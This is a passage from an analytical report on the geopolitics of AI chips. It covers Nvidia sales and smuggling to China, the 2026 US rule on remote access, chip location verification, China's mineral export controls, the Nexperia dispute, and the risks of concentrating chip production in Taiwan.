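American policy on Nvidia's sales to China thus changed direction several times in under two years, though no change in the technology explained the reversals. Legal sales during the permissive periods may have given China more compute than smuggling did. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren told the committee on 3 December that Nvidia had sold China nearly a million advanced chips. She did not define "advanced", and a million H20s would have only about 15 per cent of the TPP of a million H200s.

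### Estimates of smuggling, and prosecutions

Officials do not count chips after the sale, so estimates of smuggling vary widely. In a June 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied heavily on press reports of individual deals, and nobody knows how many deals reporters missed.

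The Financial Times estimated in July 2025, using sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months. Chinese buyers were paying about $490,000 for eight B200s. If all $1 billion had gone on B200s at that price, it would have bought about 16,000 chips, equivalent to 65,000 a year.

If most of the 140,000 chips at the middle of the CNAS range were H100s or similar, they provided more compute than the 120,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei could add in 2026 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

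CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a reseller sold 2,400 AI chips to a Malaysian shell company. The smuggler behind the company kept the chips in a data centre there long enough to deceive inspectors, then sent them to China. Setting up a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, while investigators can take years to expose one and add it to the Entity List.

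Prosecutions have covered only a small part of the trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said that people in the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. A Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the case involved about 5,000 chips, or 4 per cent of the median estimate for 2024.

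In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Its government says it has no duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so prosecutors needed an offence under Singapore's own law. The foreign direct product rule makes a resale abroad illegal under American law, but American officials depend on local police to find the servers and arrest the seller.

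### The Megaspeed investigation

The US Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips, for possible smuggling to China. Warren said at the Senate hearing that some of the company's chips had reportedly turned up in Shanghai. Huang said there that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but was still investigating the company and its affiliates, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

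Huang said he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, after some attempts to inspect shipments had been blocked. In November 2025, Huang nevertheless told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Asked about this at the hearing, he said he could not recall when he learned of the listing, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

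Huang had resigned as chief executive in November 2026 and returned 11 days later. He conceded to the senators that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said they did so after several sales and that the company had never knowingly diverted chips. He also denied giving sensitive information to a former Megaspeed executive who, according to US officials, had been in contact with a Chinese spy agency.

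Members of Congress who questioned Huang and Teter in private that week said the two men had contradicted each other. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had the controls of a company making chips for video games, as KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports.

Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice-president for global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. Huang said the head of security would report directly to him, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*. These changes may help Nvidia recognise suspicious buyers, but its staff still cannot see what happens to its chips after several resales.

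US officials also disagreed about Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for leaving the company off the Entity List when other departments wanted to add it, according to the German investor article *KI-Chip-Exportregeln* (2026). Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying he had not wanted to damage relations with China. If the Commerce Department held back for that reason, a lack of political will limited enforcement in this case more than a lack of information did.

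### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company barred from buying an AI chip could often rent one in another country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Unlike smuggling, renting broke no rule that BIS was then enforcing, and the chips stayed where the seller had sent them.

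BIS announced a rule against this on 15 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, wrote it. The rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register, which BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* dates to 19 November. Some press accounts gave the effective date as 16 November, which was when BIS filed the text for public inspection.

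A new section of the export regulations, 744.24, applies to data centres anywhere in the world. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

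The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s or H200s, 330 B200s or 5,100 H20s. Operators must count together the chips at linked sites that share work. A Chinese company could apparently still rent slightly less than the limit at each of several unconnected data centres. That would be of little use for training one large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but it could work well for serving a finished model to users.

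The rule also covers changes after the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, the operator needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must get records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if the operator withholds these records, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Renting through an intermediary or paying another company to train a model does not avoid the requirement.

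Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or social media posts, are exempt, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials may find that exemption hard to enforce, since operators could use the same chip to recommend videos at some times and train a language model at others.

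The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if whoever exports or transfers the chips reports the transactions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says these reports are due monthly. The United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement, with an exception for approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

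The five countries' cooperation matters because their customs officers and police can inspect the buildings. BIS can threaten import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion. Singapore has said it will not let companies use its territory to evade export controls, and Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

The rule may be open to challenge in court. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill giving it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

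BIS now argues that large-scale renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, when it banned exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. Yet BIS (2026) said in guidance issued on 31 May that genuine data-centre operators following the regulations could keep using their chips until further notice. An operator that rented chips to a Chinese company in 2024 would have good reason to object to a retroactive ban.

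### How a chip can prove roughly where it is

Customer checks depend on what buyers disclose. Location verification would give officials some evidence from the chip itself. During manufacture, Nvidia would store a secret cryptographic key in each chip and keep the matching public key. To check where a chip is, a server at a known location would send it a new random number each time, so that nobody could prepare the answer in advance. The chip would sign the number with its secret key and send it back. The server would check the signature and measure how long the reply took.

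No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so the greatest possible distance is

d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. The nearest part of China with large data centres, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. Light in optical fibre travels about a third more slowly, which would reduce the distance to 1,000 kilometres, but a cautious inspector would use the larger figure in case part of the route is a radio link.

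Indirect cables, busy networks and the time the chip needs to sign can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. A smuggler who used a relay in Singapore to forward each challenge to a chip in Shanghai would only lengthen the delay.

A slow reply does not prove that someone has moved a chip. A chip that takes 50 milliseconds to reply could be anywhere within 7,500 kilometres, including where it is supposed to be. Near a border, the method also needs servers close to the chips. Taipei is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese coast, so a chip there would have to reply to a local server within little more than a millisecond to show that it was not in China.

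The check does not show who is using the chip or what for. A chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company rented it, so location verification cannot enforce the November rule. The check also shows only where the secret key is, so someone who extracted the key could respond to the check from a computer in Singapore while the chip worked in China. CNAS warns that chipmakers do not usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical possession of the hardware.

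Owners could also disconnect their chips from the internet. Officials would then have to treat a loss of contact as a reason for an inspection, and Nvidia could refuse further sales. CNAS describes a stricter design in which a chip would use up a licence as it works, and would slow down or stop if the licence wasn't renewed. That would make smuggled chips much less valuable, but it would also give whoever issued the licences power over every honest customer.

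### The Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act

Congressional leaders have agreed to put both bills in the annual defence package, alongside the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Inventory monitoring could presumably mean regular reports on which chips an operator has, without measuring delay. The smuggler in Malaysia could have passed one such check while the chips were in the data centre, but not the next.

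The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Trump has said he opposes those sales, so the Act's main effect would be to keep him from allowing them if he changed his mind. H200 sales would still depend on licensing policy unless the final text also covers them.

The bill also contains provisions to restrict Chinese AI companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. If these provisions become law, BIS would have a firmer legal basis for restricting remote access than it had when it issued the November rule.

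In 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence package. The act would have given American buyers priority access to AI chips. Huang said at the hearing that the most advanced chips should go to American companies, and Senator Jim Banks, who wrote the act, asked why Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it.

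### Fleet Intelligence and the objections to tracking

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. According to Eastland, the software can track the location of processors for US government audits.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking chips was untested and might be technically infeasible. Nvidia's announcement considerably weakens that objection, at least for cooperative customers. Reuters had reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimated a chip's location from the delay in its communications with Nvidia's servers. Such software is much easier to run on an honest operator's machines than to secure against a smuggler who can modify the computer around the chip.

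The announced requirement also covers only neoclouds. A shell company could avoid it by describing itself as an ordinary business. If the company claimed to be a neocloud but never switched the software on, Nvidia would notice only by comparing its own sales records with the list of chips sending reports. A law could require this comparison for every exported chip and make resellers pass on the buyer's details.

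Customers may also fear that a tracking system will reveal confidential work. CNAS replies that a delay test need not disclose a chip's precise location or anything about what it is computing. It contrasts the secure hardware in Apple's phones, which protects the owner, with the Clipper chip, a US government design with a back door for reading private data. The reply holds for a simple exchange of signed messages, but software that also reports workloads or faults could reveal much more. The protection therefore depends on what the operator can inspect and switch off.

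American proposals to track chips give Chinese buyers a further reason for distrust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator cited such proposals when it summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia said its chips had no back doors or kill switches, and argued that adding them would help hackers. A location check does not require a kill switch, but a foreign customer could reasonably worry that Congress would ask for one next.

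CNAS argues that tracking could make American chips more attractive to buyers outside China if the government relaxed other controls in return. It recommends exempting chips with agreed security features from new export restrictions. A data centre in Malaysia might then accept regular location checks to avoid waiting months for a licence. Washington has so far tightened controls instead. The November rule added licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries two weeks before Nvidia made its software compulsory for neoclouds.

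These buyers could turn to suppliers that do not track their chips, but few of those suppliers can deliver many chips, and Huawei still doesn't have enough for its Chinese customers. For the next year or two, most foreign customers that need advanced chips will probably accept Nvidia's terms. Their distrust will hurt Nvidia more once another company has enough chips to sell.

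## China's mineral controls and the Nexperia dispute

The supplier states can keep tightening their rules on chips and machines only if they can withstand China's retaliation. China dominates the refining of gallium, germanium and the rare earths, which chipmakers and toolmakers need. Its factories also make or package many of the simple, older chips used in cars. In 2025 China restricted exports of both minerals and car chips.

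### What the minerals do

The processor in an Nvidia H200 is almost entirely silicon, so the minerals matter more for the parts around it and the machines that made it.

Gallium combined with arsenic or nitrogen makes chips that handle light, radio signals and high power better than silicon does. Data centres use such chips in the lasers that send data between servers and, increasingly, in power supplies. Silicon can replace them in some uses, but *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary, finds no effective substitute in many military ones. Germanium goes mainly into optical fibre and infrared lenses (Tolcin, 2026, *Germanium*). Chipmakers also use it, as a gas, to grow thin layers of silicon-germanium in transistors. Antimony is a flame retardant in electronics and an ingredient of some specialised chips, according to *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to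 the U.S* (Tom's Hardware, 2025).

The rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Lithography machines use neodymium magnets to move the stage that carries the wafer. These magnets often include some dysprosium or terbium to keep them strong when hot. Toolmakers also coat the inside of etching chambers with yttrium oxide because it withstands the plasma. A shortage would therefore affect toolmakers such as ASML, Lam and Tokyo Electron before chipmakers such as TSMC, delaying new machines and spare parts before it stopped a working fab.

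### Why refining is harder to replace than mining

China mines more than two-thirds of the world's rare earths, according to Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe. It also accounts for 91 per cent of refining and 94 per cent of magnet production, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). The elements are so chemically alike that refineries need hundreds of rounds of acid and solvent to separate them, which creates a great deal of waste. A new mine in Australia or California does little to reduce its owner's dependence on China if the ore still goes there for separation. Much of the skill lies in running the process, as it does in a fab. In October 2025 China also restricted exports of the technology for separating rare earths and making magnets.

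Low revenue, more than a lack of skill, limits gallium production outside China. Gallium is not mined on its own. Refineries that turn bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium, can recover about 50 grams from each tonne of ore. American companies used about 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025, which would take 380,000 tonnes of bauxite with perfect recovery, far less than one large refinery processes in a year. But at the average import price the 19 tonnes cost only about $11 million, so few refineries outside China extract it. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped between 2013 and 2016, and China now produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium.

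China's share of antimony mining was much lower, at 36 per cent in 2025, according to USGS estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

### From export licences to a rule on foreign-made goods

China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment had taken effect in July, and the Dutch ones followed in September. China added antimony in 2024. In December 2024, when Washington extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, China banned exports of all three to the United States, along with "superhard" materials such as industrial diamonds.

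In February 2025, China began requiring export licences for five more metals, including tungsten, which chipmakers use for electrical contacts. In April, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, it added seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and the magnets made from them. The April requirement covered exports to every country, so it also affected Japan and the Netherlands, even though the dispute was over American tariffs.

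On 9 October 2025 China announced controls on five more rare earths and, for the first time, on foreign-made rare-earth goods. A company outside China would have needed Beijing's permission to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). For a $250 million EUV machine, the threshold would have been $250,000 of Chinese rare earths. The rule also covered goods made with Chinese technology for extracting or processing rare earths, according to the Romanian report *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (Antena 3, 2025). Military users and companies on China's control lists could not get a licence.

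The design of China's controls closely follows the American foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over foreign products that contain a small American component or rely on American technology. China's controls would probably have been harder to enforce, because it is harder to tell where the dysprosium in a motor was refined than to find an American chip in an etching machine. China would have had to rely on paperwork from foreign companies, backed by the threat to refuse them further supplies.

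### The truce and its expiry dates

Trump responded to the October rule by threatening a further 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. He and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls and then the ban on mineral exports to the United States. Washington dropped the threatened tariff and cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent, according to Antena 3. Washington also suspended the rule that extended its export controls to affiliates of listed Chinese companies. Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the agreement included general licences for exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers.

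Both Chinese suspensions were due to end in November 2026, and China extended each by two months:

| From | Chinese measure | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| 2024 | Licences for antimony | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, and stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
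| December 2024 | Ban on sales to American military users | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths and for foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that China had extended a suspension of restrictions aimed at the United States but had not dismantled its export controls (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). The wider trade truce also expires on 10 January.

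If the president signed the MATCH Act on 20 December, the first Chinese suspension would lapse three weeks later and the second within six weeks. Beijing could then retaliate simply by not renewing them.

Japan may be in a worse position. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* mentions restrictions on rare-earth exports to Japan and says it is unclear whether Beijing will offer Tokyo similar relief. China can press supplier states one at a time by granting relief to some and not others. Washington negotiated its truce only for itself, and a Japanese government that lost its rare earths after joining American controls would have reason to hesitate the next time Washington asked for help.

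### What the controls did to prices and supplies

The price increases were large in percentage terms, but the mineral controls affected American supplies unevenly:

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium price in China, per kg | $240 (June 2023) | $420 (October 2024) | +75% |
| American import price of gallium, per kg | $439 (2024) | $580 (2025) | +32% |
| American imports of gallium metal | 11,000 kg (2024) | 25,000 kg (2025) | +127% |
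| European price of germanium metal, per kg | $1,991 (2024) | $4,100 (2025) | +106% |
| American imports of germanium metal | 21,000 kg (2024) | 7,000 kg (2025) | −67% |
| China's reported exports of germanium metal, January to September | 36,656 kg (2023) | 7,520 kg (2025) | −79% |

Antimony prices rose even faster than germanium, by 144 per cent in 2025, according to USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026).

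American gallium imports more than doubled in 2025, to 25,000 kilograms, even though China's ban was in force for most of the year. Producers outside China made only about 9,000 kilograms of primary gallium that year, so at least 16,000 kilograms of the imports must have been Chinese metal, recycled scrap or old stock. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that the ban caused shortages and that some companies sent shipments through third countries. This was easy to arrange because Canada and Germany, which produce no primary gallium, had already supplied 44 per cent of American imports between 2021 and 2024.

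Under the cost formula that Clayton and colleagues use, withdrawing 99 per cent of supply would have raised the buyer's cost by a factor of between about 3 and 100. The import price rose by only a third because middlemen kept selling. The increase added about $3.5 million to the cost of 25,000 kilograms.

The ban on germanium worked better. American buyers partly made up for the lost metal by importing more germanium dioxide, which in recent years has come mostly from Belgium and Canada, but combined imports of metal and dioxide still fell by a quarter, from 32,000 kilograms to 24,000. China's exports to the rest of the world also fell sharply, although only the United States faced a ban. China's licensing system, which remains in force, seems to have caused much of this decline.

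Licensing also makes it harder to build reserves. USGS's *Gallium* (2025) reports that every Chinese shipment needed a committed end user, so buyers abroad could not easily replace their shrinking stocks.

### How the Netherlands took control of Nexperia

Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and owned by the Chinese electronics group Wingtech. It makes transistors, diodes and other simple chips. Before the dispute, a single plant in Dongguan, in southern China, packaged and tested about 70 per cent of its shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

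In June 2025 American officials warned the Dutch government that Nexperia might lose access to the US market if its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech, kept his post. Court papers revealed the warning, according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). Wingtech was already on the Entity List, and the American rule on affiliates would have extended the same restrictions to Nexperia.

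At the end of September the Dutch economics ministry took the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The ministry said it feared that technology, money and production assets could go abroad. It acted under the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no Dutch government had used before, according to Forrester's *The Netherlands Targets Chip Governance*.

Some of Nexperia's officials also went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes. After a hearing on 7 October, the court found valid reasons to doubt that Zhang was managing the company properly and suspended him, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked* (2025). The court put the voting rights on Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator.

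China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia* describes carmakers around the world scrambling for supplies and alternatives. Diodes are cheap, but a carmaker cannot finish a car without them. According to Forrester, approving replacement parts takes 6 to 18 months.

China let shipments resume after the Busan summit and talks with the Netherlands. On 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order, calling this a "show of goodwill". The court's measures stayed in force, according to the correction to *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (Calatayud and Kirby, 2025), although some early reports said that Wingtech had regained control of Nexperia.

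### Two companies in practice

In October 2025, Nexperia's Chinese units stopped taking instructions from the head office in Nijmegen. Head office accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). In February 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into possible mismanagement. The court found that the split had severely disrupted production and endangered deliveries to customers, according to Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*.

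Each side has since sued the other in its own courts. Wingtech sued Nexperia in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), and in August 2026 the court froze up to 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets until August 2029. The Standard's *Chinese court freezes 2.14 bln yuan of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026) notes that the freeze did not change the company's management. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two of the Chinese units, which it accuses of building a rival supply chain, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*.

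On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its claims in China, with fines of up to €300 million. The court-appointed officials may now ask investors about buying a stake in Nexperia. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech claims these officials proposed splitting the company, leaving Wingtech with the Chinese part and a minority stake in the rest. The officials deny preparing a split. According to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal force in China.

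Nexperia and its Chinese units are each replacing what the other used to supply. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia, in the Philippines and with outside manufacturers, while the Chinese units have found domestic wafer suppliers.

### Older chips as a means of retaliation

The Dutch government had legal authority over Nexperia's headquarters, patents and management, but China had authority over the plant that most of the chips passed through. In the short run the plant mattered more, because a Chinese official could stop deliveries within days, while new capacity in Malaysia takes months to install and carmakers take even longer to approve it.

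China has much more of this kind of capacity than one packaging plant, because its foundries also make many of the older chips used in cars and consumer electronics. These are not AI chips, and disrupting car production does not reduce the compute available to American AI developers. But carmakers are large employers, and they complain to the same governments that decide on export controls. AI servers contain ordinary power chips and diodes, so a broader Chinese embargo could also delay data centres.

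The block also did lasting damage to China's position. Nexperia had routed most of its products through Dongguan because that was cheap and convenient, and other companies can now see the danger of doing the same. Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner, has not gained from the dispute either. Its sales fell by more than 90 per cent in the first half of 2026, although most of that fall probably reflects its loss of control over Nexperia rather than a collapse in chip sales.

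### The two kinds of pressure compared

| | China's minerals and older chips | The supplier states' machines, memory and AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Other refineries and chip factories could use known methods, but heavy rare earths have few refiners outside China | None for EUV machines, and poor ones for high-bandwidth memory |
| Stocks | American consumers of gallium hold about nine weeks' supply | Chinese companies bought 13 million memory stacks and hundreds of immersion machines in advance |
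| Time to effect | Days or weeks for Nexperia's chips, months for rare earths | Up to two years for memory, longer for EUV |
| Main losers in the target countries | Carmakers, electronics companies and arms makers | Huawei, SMIC and Chinese AI developers |
| Main losers at home | Metal exporters and Wingtech | ASML, Tokyo Electron and Nvidia |

China's measures quickly cause widespread harm, whereas the supplier states' controls work slowly but directly reduce China's compute. The memory control alone has probably prevented Huawei from making a large part of the AI processors it could otherwise have made in 2026, and no Chinese measure has had a comparable effect on Nvidia's output.

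China can also stop and restart its pressure more easily. Its rare-earth exports fell for three straight months in 2025 and then rose by 75 per cent between September and October, according to Antena 3. Chinese officials can grant or delay licences depending on how trade talks are going. Washington can do the same with finished chips, but a lithography machine, once delivered, keeps working for many years.

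### Whether retaliation has already limited American policy

According to a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, the Chinese controls helped pressure Washington into backing down in 2025. The clearest sign of this is that Washington suspended the affiliates rule, an export control, in the same deal in which China suspended its own controls. The decision to leave Megaspeed off the Entity List also fits this account, since Trump defended it as a way to protect relations with China.

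The effect on the Netherlands was quicker. The Dutch government gave up its emergency powers within about eight weeks, after China had shown that it could cut off parts to Europe's car industry. But the court's measures kept Wingtech from regaining control, so the government kept what it had wanted most.

It is hard to say how much China's mineral controls explain American restraint. Tariffs, soybeans and fentanyl were part of the same negotiations, and Nvidia was separately lobbying to sell more to China. Trump still refused to sell Blackwell chips to China after the truce. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule broke the two leaders' understandings, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of the mineral ban. The next day, Washington announced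 plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

The threat therefore does not stop every new control, but it may have more influence on which controls Washington chooses and when. Beijing also has a reason not to carry out the threat too often, because each use attracts more investment to refineries outside China. Beijing has kept the ban in reserve with Congress about to vote on the MATCH Act, and January will be a better test of its resolve than November was.

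### How soon the mineral dependence could end

The world's 2025 output of primary gallium would have cost about $380 million at the Chinese price of October 2024, roughly the price of one and a half EUV machines, so governments could afford to replace it. Schnebele estimates that plants in Germany, Hungary, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Ukraine could still make about 100,000 kilograms a year in total, five times what American companies use, though some have been idle for more than a decade. The US government awarded $29.9 million in November 2025 for a plant in Louisiana that would recover gallium from industrial waste, and companies have announced projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea.

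A gallium reserve would be cheaper still. Enough gallium for two years of American consumption would cost about $22 million at the 2025 import price, although a large buyer would push the price up and China's end-user checks would make the gallium harder to buy. Gallium does not become obsolete in storage, unlike the Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled.

Companies have little reason to build gallium plants outside China without government support. China can make 1.6 million kilograms of gallium a year but produces only 900,000, so it could undercut any newcomer by producing more. New plants would probably need a guaranteed price or a government customer for as long as that threat lasted. In November 2025, Tom's Hardware expected no new Western source of gallium, germanium or antimony to reach a large scale within a year. A year later, China was still extending its suspensions of the mineral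 controls because the US government valued them.

Rare earths will take longer. American companies have expanded separation in California and metal-making in New Hampshire, and Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would "catch" China within ten months. Freedom Bunker calls that overly optimistic and reports that China is expected to dominate the supply chain until at least 2030. By then China may have made working chips with its own EUV machine, though it probably won't be mass-producing them. The supplier states should be able to replace Chinese gallium well before China can replace their EUV machines, because the process for producing gallium is old and the quantities are small. For heavy rare earths, their lead could be only a few years.

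## Taiwan and the risk of making most advanced chips in one place

The supplier states could buy a two-year reserve of gallium for about $22 million. They have no comparable protection against losing Taiwan, where TSMC makes and packages most of the world's AI chips. Customers already buy nearly every AI chip TSMC can produce, which leaves few to stockpile, and a stored chip loses much of its value when the next generation arrives.

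### What would stop if Taiwan closed

Bloomberg Economics (2026) found that Taiwan had 62 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips in 2024, and 31 per cent for less advanced ones. Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at more than 90 per cent, including those it makes outside Taiwan. Taiwan's share of AI chips is probably closer to 90 per cent than to 62, since Nvidia is TSMC's largest customer.

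TSMC's newest processes are concentrated in the fewest places. The 3-nanometre process brought in 30 per cent of its wafer revenue and the 2-nanometre process 3 per cent, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC won't make 3-nanometre chips abroad until 2027, so about a third of that revenue came from processes it ran only in Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the 2-nanometre share had risen to 8 per cent by the third quarter.

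Packaging is another weakness. TSMC began early construction of its first packaging plant in Arizona only in 2026. *TSMC планирует построить 12 фабов в Аризоне* (MForum.ru, 2026) cites unnamed industry sources who did not expect volume production there before 2028. Until then, AI processors made in Phoenix will normally have to be sent to Taiwan for packaging before they can be used.

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at the equivalent of 23 million H100s, or about 1.9 million a month. If nearly all of that passes through Taiwan, a two-week closure would deprive Nvidia's customers of as much new compute as Huawei makes in the whole year.

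An earthquake would probably do the least damage. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC said it had recovered more than 70 per cent of its tools within ten hours. Its fabs are spread along the west coast from Hsinchu to Kaohsiung, so a single earthquake is unlikely to disable them all, though it can ruin many of the wafers being processed.

A blockade would leave the fabs intact but stop chips from getting out and materials and fuel from getting in. Bloomberg Economics expects that customers would run out of chips within weeks and that idle fabs could take months to resume exports.

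War could destroy the fabs or cut their power, and engineers might refuse to work under attack. TSMC has around 200 EUV machines and ASML ships about 70 a year, so replacing them all would take almost three years even if ASML supplied no one else.

### Estimates of the economic loss

Bloomberg Economics puts the first-year cost of a war over Taiwan between the United States and China at $10.6 trillion. It gives these losses as shares of each economy's output:

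| | War | Blockade | Higher tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% | – |
| South Korea | 23% | – | – |
| Japan | 14.7% | – | – |
| China | 11% | 8.9% | 0.6% |
| European Union | 10.9% | – | – |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |

The estimates assume that the war and the blockade each last a year, although Bloomberg Economics considers a war of a few months plausible and thinks a blockade would end much sooner. Taiwan's 40 per cent loss in a war is also assumed, based on other modern conflicts. In the war scenario, trade between the United States and China stops, American allies put 50 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods, and China withholds its own older chips. Output of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75 per cent, and output of other industries that use chips falls by 65 per cent. In a blockade, these falls are 60 and 30 per cent.

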